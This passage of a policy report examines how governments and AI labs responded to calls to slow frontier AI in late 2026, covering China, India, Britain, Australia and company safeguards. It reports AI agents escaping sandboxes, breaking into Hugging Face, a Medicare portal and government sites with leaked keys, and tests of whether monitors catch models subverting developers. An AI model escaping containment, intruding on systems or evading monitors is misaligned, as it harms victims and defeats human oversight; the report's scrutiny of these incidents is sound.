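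The bill's weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after signing, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Amodei thought a swarm might become able to take over the internet at least a year before that, and Coxon thought recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027 or 2028. If the MONITOR Act applied only at release, it would, like Amodei's checkpoint, come too late for accidents during internal tests.

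Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and if Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him. Sponsors often attach an unpopular measure to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump's remark about guardrails leaves some room for compromise, but a limit on how fast capabilities grow is hard to describe as anything other than robust regulation.

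### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the company heads' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four of the five companies were by then also defending a suit that accused them of agreeing to slow down.

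The warnings help the plaintiffs because a company can hardly call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has described it in public. Anthropic, for example, told investors in its draft share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a warning about the future does not prove that a business practice is unfair today. California law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property through the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff to deal with the problem, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. Even then, a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced to build, which Congress has not done.

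The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack have a simpler task, because the attack has already happened and OpenAI has published much of the evidence. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

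## China's response

No American law or agreement between American labs can bind Chinese companies. Amodei conceded this in his essay, writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Chinese replies appeared within two days. Most were about his plans for China, with little on whether AI should slow down.

Officials were more restrained than the newspapers. On 14 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo answered that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

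The commerce ministry may not have responded to Amodei. Stan reported that it had called his essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. But the article Stan relied on, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), also describes a statement the ministry made days before the essay. American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the ministry called the accusation groundless. It was probably responding to that accusation when it made the remark about hegemony.

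### The "Cold War playbook"

The accusation Reuters quoted in its account of the ten days came from a 13 September editorial in Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper. It is a state paper, but its editorials are often harsher than official policy. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) gives the editorial's central charge in English, that Amodei wanted to hold back China's AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

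In the Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reprinted, the editors acknowledge that rapid progress has brought a risk of losing control of the technology, and they call this a problem for all humanity. But they argue that Amodei has turned a shared technical problem into a political one. They say that China is among the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so a slowdown that leaves it out would be meaningless, and that splitting the industry in two would make accidents more likely.

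Amodei's essay gave the editors plenty of material. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and asked Washington for three kinds of restriction.

| What Amodei asked for | What it would do | Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China | Limit the computing power of Chinese labs | It holds back a competitor in the name of safety |
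| Stop distillation | Make it harder to copy what American models can do | Many AI companies use the technique |
| Protect trained models from theft | Stop China from getting a finished model without training it | The editorial lists this as containment, without a separate argument |

He expected these measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. According to a report on 凤凰网 from the Chinese news site Guancha, he also wanted strict verification of any agreement, and global pacing that would preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term.

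The Global Times editorial was right about the purpose of the restrictions, which Amodei had stated himself, but it was less fair about the rest of the plan. Letting outside evaluators into Anthropic and slowing American labs do nothing to contain China, and protecting models from theft does not restrict anyone's lawful research. The paper's news report also quoted Amodei misleadingly. He had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but the report kept only "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which makes it sound as if he ranked China above the United States.

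The Chinese objection is much stronger when applied to the bargain on offer. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed. China would then need twelve months to get where the United States is now. A slowdown that looks equal would therefore preserve the American lead in capability, and export controls would widen it.

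A commentary published on Huxiu (虎嗅网) called the proposal a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to murder the guest. It said China might have to accept American methods of testing models and monitoring chips as international rules if it joined, and that Washington could accuse it of shirking responsibility for safety if it refused.

This distrust predated the essay. In a May paper, Anthropic had argued that US safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States first defended its lead in computing power. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and said Anthropic should have advocated dialogue. The phrase "Cold War playbook" had already appeared outside China, in a Decoder headline about an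 earlier Amodei essay.

Whether the United States should secure a lead in AI before negotiating with China depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that export controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which later controls could not reach. This may happen too late to matter if the critical period is the next two or three years. But if that period is more than a decade away, the United States could use up its leverage early and face a self-sufficient rival when it most wants a deal.

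Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) went further than the evidence allows when they said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. By that reasoning, it is hard to think of an American policy that would not count as containment. The experts also called for the major economies to coordinate.

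### Was anyone in China alarmed?

Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that "no one in China is having the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment", but gave no evidence. The public mood did differ. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a country that watched Coxon's resignation "skeptically from afar", and technologists who increasingly saw American warnings as anti-Chinese ideology.

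Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post on 13 September that went viral. He specialises in writing kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, and he expected AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", since other companies would build such AI and end his career even if he held back.

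Coxon, who had described the same trap at Anthropic, feared extinction and left. Liu instead feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang reports that readers overwhelmingly supported him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, so it is evidence of his and his readers' views, not of company policy.

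The three specialists whom Global Times interviewed also rejected Amodei's plan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from making AI seem more dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure". But he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Global Times had just denounced the essay and was unlikely to seek out people who agreed with it, so these interviews can't show what most Chinese researchers thought.

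Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times and one of the essay's harshest critics, wrote that people in Chinese technology circles had accepted Amodei's reasoning as an attempt to protect humanity. Hu (胡, 2026), in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, respected these people and believed that Amodei's concern about safety was real, but still thought the plan would be a "cage" for Chinese AI, as his title puts it.

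The day before, Hu had presented loss of control as an American problem. He said the United States had grown a huge artificial brain without a body of factories, power stations and practical uses to keep it busy. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already busy with a task, and nothing suggests that more factories would have stopped them from cheating. Hu also estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones. If so, between October 2026 and January 2027 they would match the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, and Chinese labs would have the same problem.

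There is also older evidence of concern in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that did not rule out AI systems copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by May 2026 two Chinese scholars had joined Senator Sanders's panel on AI's "existential threat", and that allies of the American technology industry criticised him for hosting it. A research centre at Fudan University has discussed Anthropic's warning that self-improving AI could outpace governments. ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Those risks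 might mean spying and political unrest as much as escaped agents.

Berkowitz's sentence therefore describes the public mood reasonably well, but not Chinese expert opinion. Whether it describes the views of Chinese company heads is harder to judge, because what executives say in public is a weak guide to what they are discussing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, had worked together for several weeks before OpenAI confirmed it.

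### Rules for products, not for pace

Bensinger and Seetharaman write that China proposes to regulate AI safety through developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China already had rules of this kind. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has been responsible for what its service produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

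A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks from political subversion to discrimination and privacy breaches. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor.

A model could pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. Even a model that answered every question perfectly could still break out of a sandbox, because the questions test a model's answers and the summer's incidents involved actions by agents. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's.

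They don't limit the pace of development either. A lab can train a much stronger model while officials examine the last one. Requiring approval may delay a launch, as the proposed MONITOR Act would in the United States, but it doesn't limit computing power, capability or the use of AI in research. If China ever wants such limits, it has the advantage that its developers are already used to asking permission. Congress has yet to create a regulator that could refuse permission.

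### The hotline, the export list and Moonshot

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay but still insisted on export controls. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline with China could stop either government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

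But somebody has to know about an incident before reporting it on the hotline. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, and Australia did not hear about the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. With delays like these, hotline messages would usually come too late to serve as warnings. The hotline also does nothing to slow development.

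On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

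These controls restrict who may receive Chinese technology but don't limit how quickly companies improve it. They could make cooperation harder if each government treats its models as a strategic asset. But they could also let officials stop a dangerous model from leaving the country, which matters because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

The Chinese company Moonshot showed a little restraint a week later, without waiting for its rivals. For safety, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain. On 4 November it published the weights, the numbers that make up the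 trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can try to teach it what Moonshot left out.

### What Beijing would have to accept

To limit the pace of AI development, China would need rules that apply to models during training, before any public release. It would also have to let foreigners verify compliance, through inspectors or monitoring devices in its data centres. That is probably the hardest demand, because the Huxiu commentary objects to this kind of verification, and a government that suspects containment will see inspectors as spies. Even after China stopped, developers elsewhere could keep improving the open models that Chinese companies had published.

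Washington would have to offer China something in return, most obviously chips, but Amodei's plan rules that out. Allowing China a fixed number of chips in monitored data centres might give it a reason to admit inspectors, but it would also shrink the American lead that Amodei wants to protect.

Smaller agreements need much less trust. Both governments could list the kinds of incident they will report over the hotline, or compare tests for agents that escape their sandboxes, without revealing how they train their models. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), a July editorial in Global Times, broadly accepted an American columnist's comparison, in which the United States guards AI like a nuclear weapon while China treats it more like nuclear energy, something to share and sell. Even countries that regard nuclear power as an ordinary industry report serious reactor accidents to their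 neighbours, under a convention that governments adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

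## India, Britain and Australia: countries that do not lead the race

China's labs are close enough to the frontier that Washington has to consider them in any plan to slow down. India, Britain and Australia have less to bargain with. No company based in India or Australia builds the most capable models, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to Alphabet. These governments can't slow the race by holding back a leading company of their own, but their countries will still be affected by whatever the labs release and by any accidents.

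### What Indian officials said

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit, the first of its kind in the Global South, according to The Star's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2026). The series had begun as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The word "Impact" suited India, which was more interested in how AI could help farms and clinics than in whether it might escape control. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the IT ministry published guidelines in November 2025, and that in December the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and regulators were enough for now.

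In July Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister of India, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that AI needed human oversight and that developing countries needed more support to help write the rules (ANI, *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue*, 2026).

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, responded mildly to the alarm of September. Gulte Telugu's *ఏఐ దూకుడుకు బ్రేకులు?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, reports an interview in which he said regulation had a role in protecting users but should not obstruct the technology. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as wanting it to focus on "safety related to AI use". He talked mainly about deepfakes, and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for AI's risks. Webindia123's *PM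 has given guidance to democratise technology* (2026) reports that he said the same day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had directed that technology be democratised. He also called for wider use of AI in farming, health care and education.

Two weeks later, on 23 October, he went further and said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. This reversed the position of the previous December, and EconoTimes notes that he did not say what had prompted the change. The Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy, in *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), linked the plan to worldwide concern about models that secretly break their restrictions. The newspaper's explanation is plausible, but the minister did not offer it himself.

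The consultation paper was due by 8 November but had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). If that is the real reason, India's officials would benefit in practice from slower AI development, because the technology is changing too quickly for them to finish the paper.

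In these remarks, Vaishnaw neither asked the labs to slow down nor opposed the idea. His planned law seems to be mostly about how people use AI in India, and a lab in California could obey such a law while training at any speed. His most relevant proposal was for the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He probably counts India among them, since in January he cited a Stanford ranking that put it third. Such rankings count skilled workers and research as well as leading models, so a country can rank high without a frontier lab.

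### Why a slowdown looks different from India

The argument that India's interests differ comes mostly from outside the government. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India was not yet advancing frontier AI, so spreading the technology and managing the consequences were more urgent. Vincent Belinga, a World Bank economist, advised India to expand the use of existing applications and invest only selectively in frontier capabilities (Webindia123, *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications*, 2026). Srikanth Velamakanni, who heads the software industry association Nasscom, said Indian companies would have five to ten years of AI to put to use even if innovation stopped immediately (Business Today, *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway*, 2026).

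Figures on paid use make his estimate believable. In the United States 23.1% of firms paid for AI tools, while in India only 3.5% did, according to Vismay Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*. If the Indian share doubled every two years, it would take about five and a half years to reach the present American level:

2 × log₂(23.1 / 3.5) ≈ 5.4 years.

These figures leave out the many Indians who use free chatbots. But a delay to the next models does little harm to firms that have not yet bought today's.

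The effect on jobs is harder to predict. *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in China's Global Times, reports that India's software service exports rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the 2025–26 financial year, while the industry lost a net 1,427 jobs in that year's third quarter. The industry employs more than five million people, so employment was almost flat, whereas exports used to grow largely because companies hired more engineers. Slower AI progress would give those companies more time to retrain staff, but it would not bring back work that current models can already do.

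Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubts that the labs will stop improving their models. "They need to walk the talk," he told Das (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*. He blamed competition and distrust between countries. Another reason, he said, is that AI now needs only money for infrastructure to improve, whereas earlier technologies needed skilled people. This is an exaggeration, since labs still pay researchers very high salaries. To the extent he is right, though, it is bad news for India, which has plenty of engineers but much less capital than the United States.

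India recently unveiled Chariot-1, a series of home-grown models that Lan describes as the first of several such projects. A slowdown would help India catch up only if its developers advanced faster than the leaders. Suppose, for illustration, that Indian developers advance at 0.3 of the leaders' old pace. If the leaders slow to half speed, the gap still grows by 0.2 months every month. If they stop completely, a two-year gap takes 24 / 0.3 = 80 months to close. Indian developers who build on other countries' open models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly.

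Losing access to American models is a more immediate risk, and Indian officials have taken a position on it. On 25 June, while American export controls were keeping Anthropic's two best models off the market, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was in Washington discussing India's request for assurances against abrupt cutoffs. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India wanted to build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure, and that the Americans offered trusted partners consistent access. Future administrations might not keep such an assurance.

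Pacing rules could create a similar dependence if the leading countries write them. India never signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and called it discriminatory. An AI agreement that let existing frontier labs continue under supervision but barred newcomers would invite the same complaint. A limit that applied equally to every developer would be fairer, though it would still preserve the leaders' advantage.

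Some Indian commentators conclude that the country should try to shape the rules early. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argued on 18 September that India should use the moment to set an example for emerging economies through its own legislation. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) ("ahimsa" means non-violence) had the subheading "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence".

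India has a direct interest in safety too, because a runaway agent can attack an Indian server as easily as an American one. OpenAI and Anthropic left several of the affected organisations unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether any were Indian. Since 2022 India has required organisations to report cyber incidents to a government agency within six hours of noticing them. The deadline is strict, but two organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

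### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain entered September without a law on frontier AI. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Britain's strongest contribution so far was the technical work of its AI Security Institute. The institute, set up after the Bletchley summit, had tested Claude Mythos 5 and publicly reported the model's unauthorised actions on the internet.

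The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out a broader position in a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

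None of these four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. The Compact resembles the White House Accord more than it resembles Amodei's proposals for coordination between countries, although its disclosure rules could help governments that now learn of break-ins months late. Human oversight could affect the pace if members interpreted it as forbidding AI systems from developing their successors without human involvement. Burnham's warning about a tipping point suggests that he might want this, but others could sign the same text and mean only that somebody should be able to switch a model off.

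The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, because the United States, China, India and Australia all belong to it. But it works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations. In 2019 its members, including the United States and China, endorsed principles for "human-centred" AI that covered safety and accountability, but the labs kept racing. Trump still opposed robust regulation, so a compact mild enough for him to sign may add little to the 2019 principles.

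Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British rules would then fit those of other countries, and Google would have less reason to move research out of London. But any reluctant G20 member could delay Britain's law. Britain could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London without anyone else's consent, a power that Modi and the Australian government lack. If the tipping point is as near as Burnham fears, waiting for a consensus in 2027 is a considerable risk.

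### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had also been moving away from new AI laws. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses, such as testing and human oversight, but it dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The breach of the Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent put pressure on the government to reconsider. By November it was planning tougher measures, which Information Age called a "crackdown" in a headline.

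The breach exposed a gap in Australian privacy law, which makes the organisation that holds personal data responsible for reporting a serious leak. The law assumes that this organisation knows about the break-in, and it does not require the developer of an AI agent to report which systems the agent has broken into. The government therefore depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. A new law could require developers to notify the affected organisation and the government within, say, 72 hours of discovering a break-in. Because OpenAI took months to discover some of its own incidents, the law would also have to require monitoring good enough to find them.

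Australia has shown that it will regulate American technology companies despite their objections. Since December 2025 it has required social media platforms to keep out children under 16 or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. But companies can retaliate. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week during a dispute over paying publishers, and the government amended its bill. An AI lab could withhold a model from Australia, which would hurt Australian users without stopping the lab from training models.

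### What a country without a leading lab can do about the pace

| | What the labs want there | What its government has chosen | A stronger measure it could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Users, engineers and sites for data centres | A consultation on a law, now delayed | Attach safety conditions to support for data centres |
| Britain | Researchers, including Google DeepMind's | Government testing and a G20 compact | Regulate frontier research done in Britain |
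| Australia | Customers, including public agencies | A planned crackdown | Require developers to find and report break-ins |

India's measure looks the most powerful on paper, because frontier labs need enormous amounts of computing. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) describes a data centre boom driven by a 20-year tax holiday and by cheap land and power. In return, India could have set conditions such as inspectors in the buildings or a report on any large training run. But Rhodium finds that India is building capacity faster than it can use it. India therefore needs foreign customers and is in a weak position to set conditions, and a lab that disliked them could train elsewhere.

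An essay in the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) collection from the New Delhi summit suggests a slower route to influence. India would look for bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, build up work such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations. This would give it some of the influence that countries with essential chip factories already have. It would take years, however, and India might prefer to use the influence to secure chips and access to models, which it has already asked for, than to press for slower development.

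Britain's measure covers frontier research, but only at Google DeepMind. If DeepMind alone had to slow down, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain, and Google could move the work to California. Australia's measure would not restrict training. It might still slow labs a little, because a lab that had to find and report every break-in would have a reason to improve its sandboxes before running a more capable model in them.

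India, Britain and Australia would have more influence together. They have more than 1.5 billion people between them, and all three governments have shown some interest in stricter oversight. They could adopt the same reporting rule and let Britain's institute run tests for all of them, without waiting for the G20. The labs would then face one demand instead of three, and would find it harder to punish any one country by withdrawing a model. Their combined population overstates their bargaining power, though, because so few Indian firms pay for AI. A shared reporting rule would also be hard to turn into a shared limit on the speed of AI development, since India wants assured access to the best models at least as much as it wants them to be safe.

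## What the companies did after September

By early December no government had limited how fast AI companies could develop stronger models, so any slowdown depended on the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised the most in September, each stopped or delayed some training during the autumn, but both also released stronger models.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September, eight days after Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing, a research model at OpenAI escaped a training environment that the company had meant to keep offline. While trying to answer a research question, it found a way to contact a chatbot on the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running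 until staff ended the job by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to either dismiss an alert about a critical boundary or pause the activity. The company broke that rule about a month after announcing it, unless it considered this boundary non-critical. It still responded faster than in July, when five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the shutdown on its research computers.

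OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one with better alignment. Some of the computing power spent on the abandoned run was wasted, which probably delayed that model by more than eleven days.

OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape, but KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, suggests that the probing led to it. OpenAI announced the pause several days late, within hours of disclosing other incidents. Its agents had used access keys found online to get Census Bureau data. Transluce, a research group, also reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign that the attempt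 had affected its systems.

### New rules for training and release

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to predict than aircraft.

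On 23 October OpenAI said it would cut off internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company's strongest models continually test the containment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system should stop a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

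The 35 seconds would have saved little time on 20 September, because most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. The automatic stop would have helped much more, but an automatic stop failed that day. METR separately tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and in October reported gaps, some of which OpenAI has since closed.

None of these rules limits how capable a model may become or how soon OpenAI may train the next one. But following them takes time and computing power, and Altman had said in September that pacing would slow progress in this way, so by his definition OpenAI kept its word.

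### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

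Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, but it can also enforce them more strictly against people who embarrass it. An outsider would need to know what the three told METR, what they had permission to share, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could make employees more careful about what they say to outside evaluators, including the four groups OpenAI invited in five weeks later.

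### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic had promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. It made its first such arrangement on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

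*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Karpf had objected to this funding arrangement. A large consulting firm can afford to lose one client, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened those businesses could hurt its sales.

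The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to cut some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

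Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which lost passwords to another lab's agents, may end up checking Anthropic's agents.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms of the agreements.

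Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One confirmed case would refute the third claim, but no search can fully prove it, because Apollo might miss a case. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find problems during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

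Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Altman had welcomed evaluators with employee-like access, but OpenAI gives each group "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment. An employee with such limits would struggle to find a problem that nobody had foreseen when writing the contract. The programme probably satisfies the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited and whose terms are much less demanding.

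The rule about conversations may be a bigger obstacle. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The agreements include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts of interest, which address one of Karpf's concerns, that evaluators would soften their findings in the hope of a job.

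### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published the first of three relevant documents, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

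This was a fairly light review under the old terms. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no cuts. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which matters more for future models than for July's.

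On 5 November METR published two assessments based on much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research with the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

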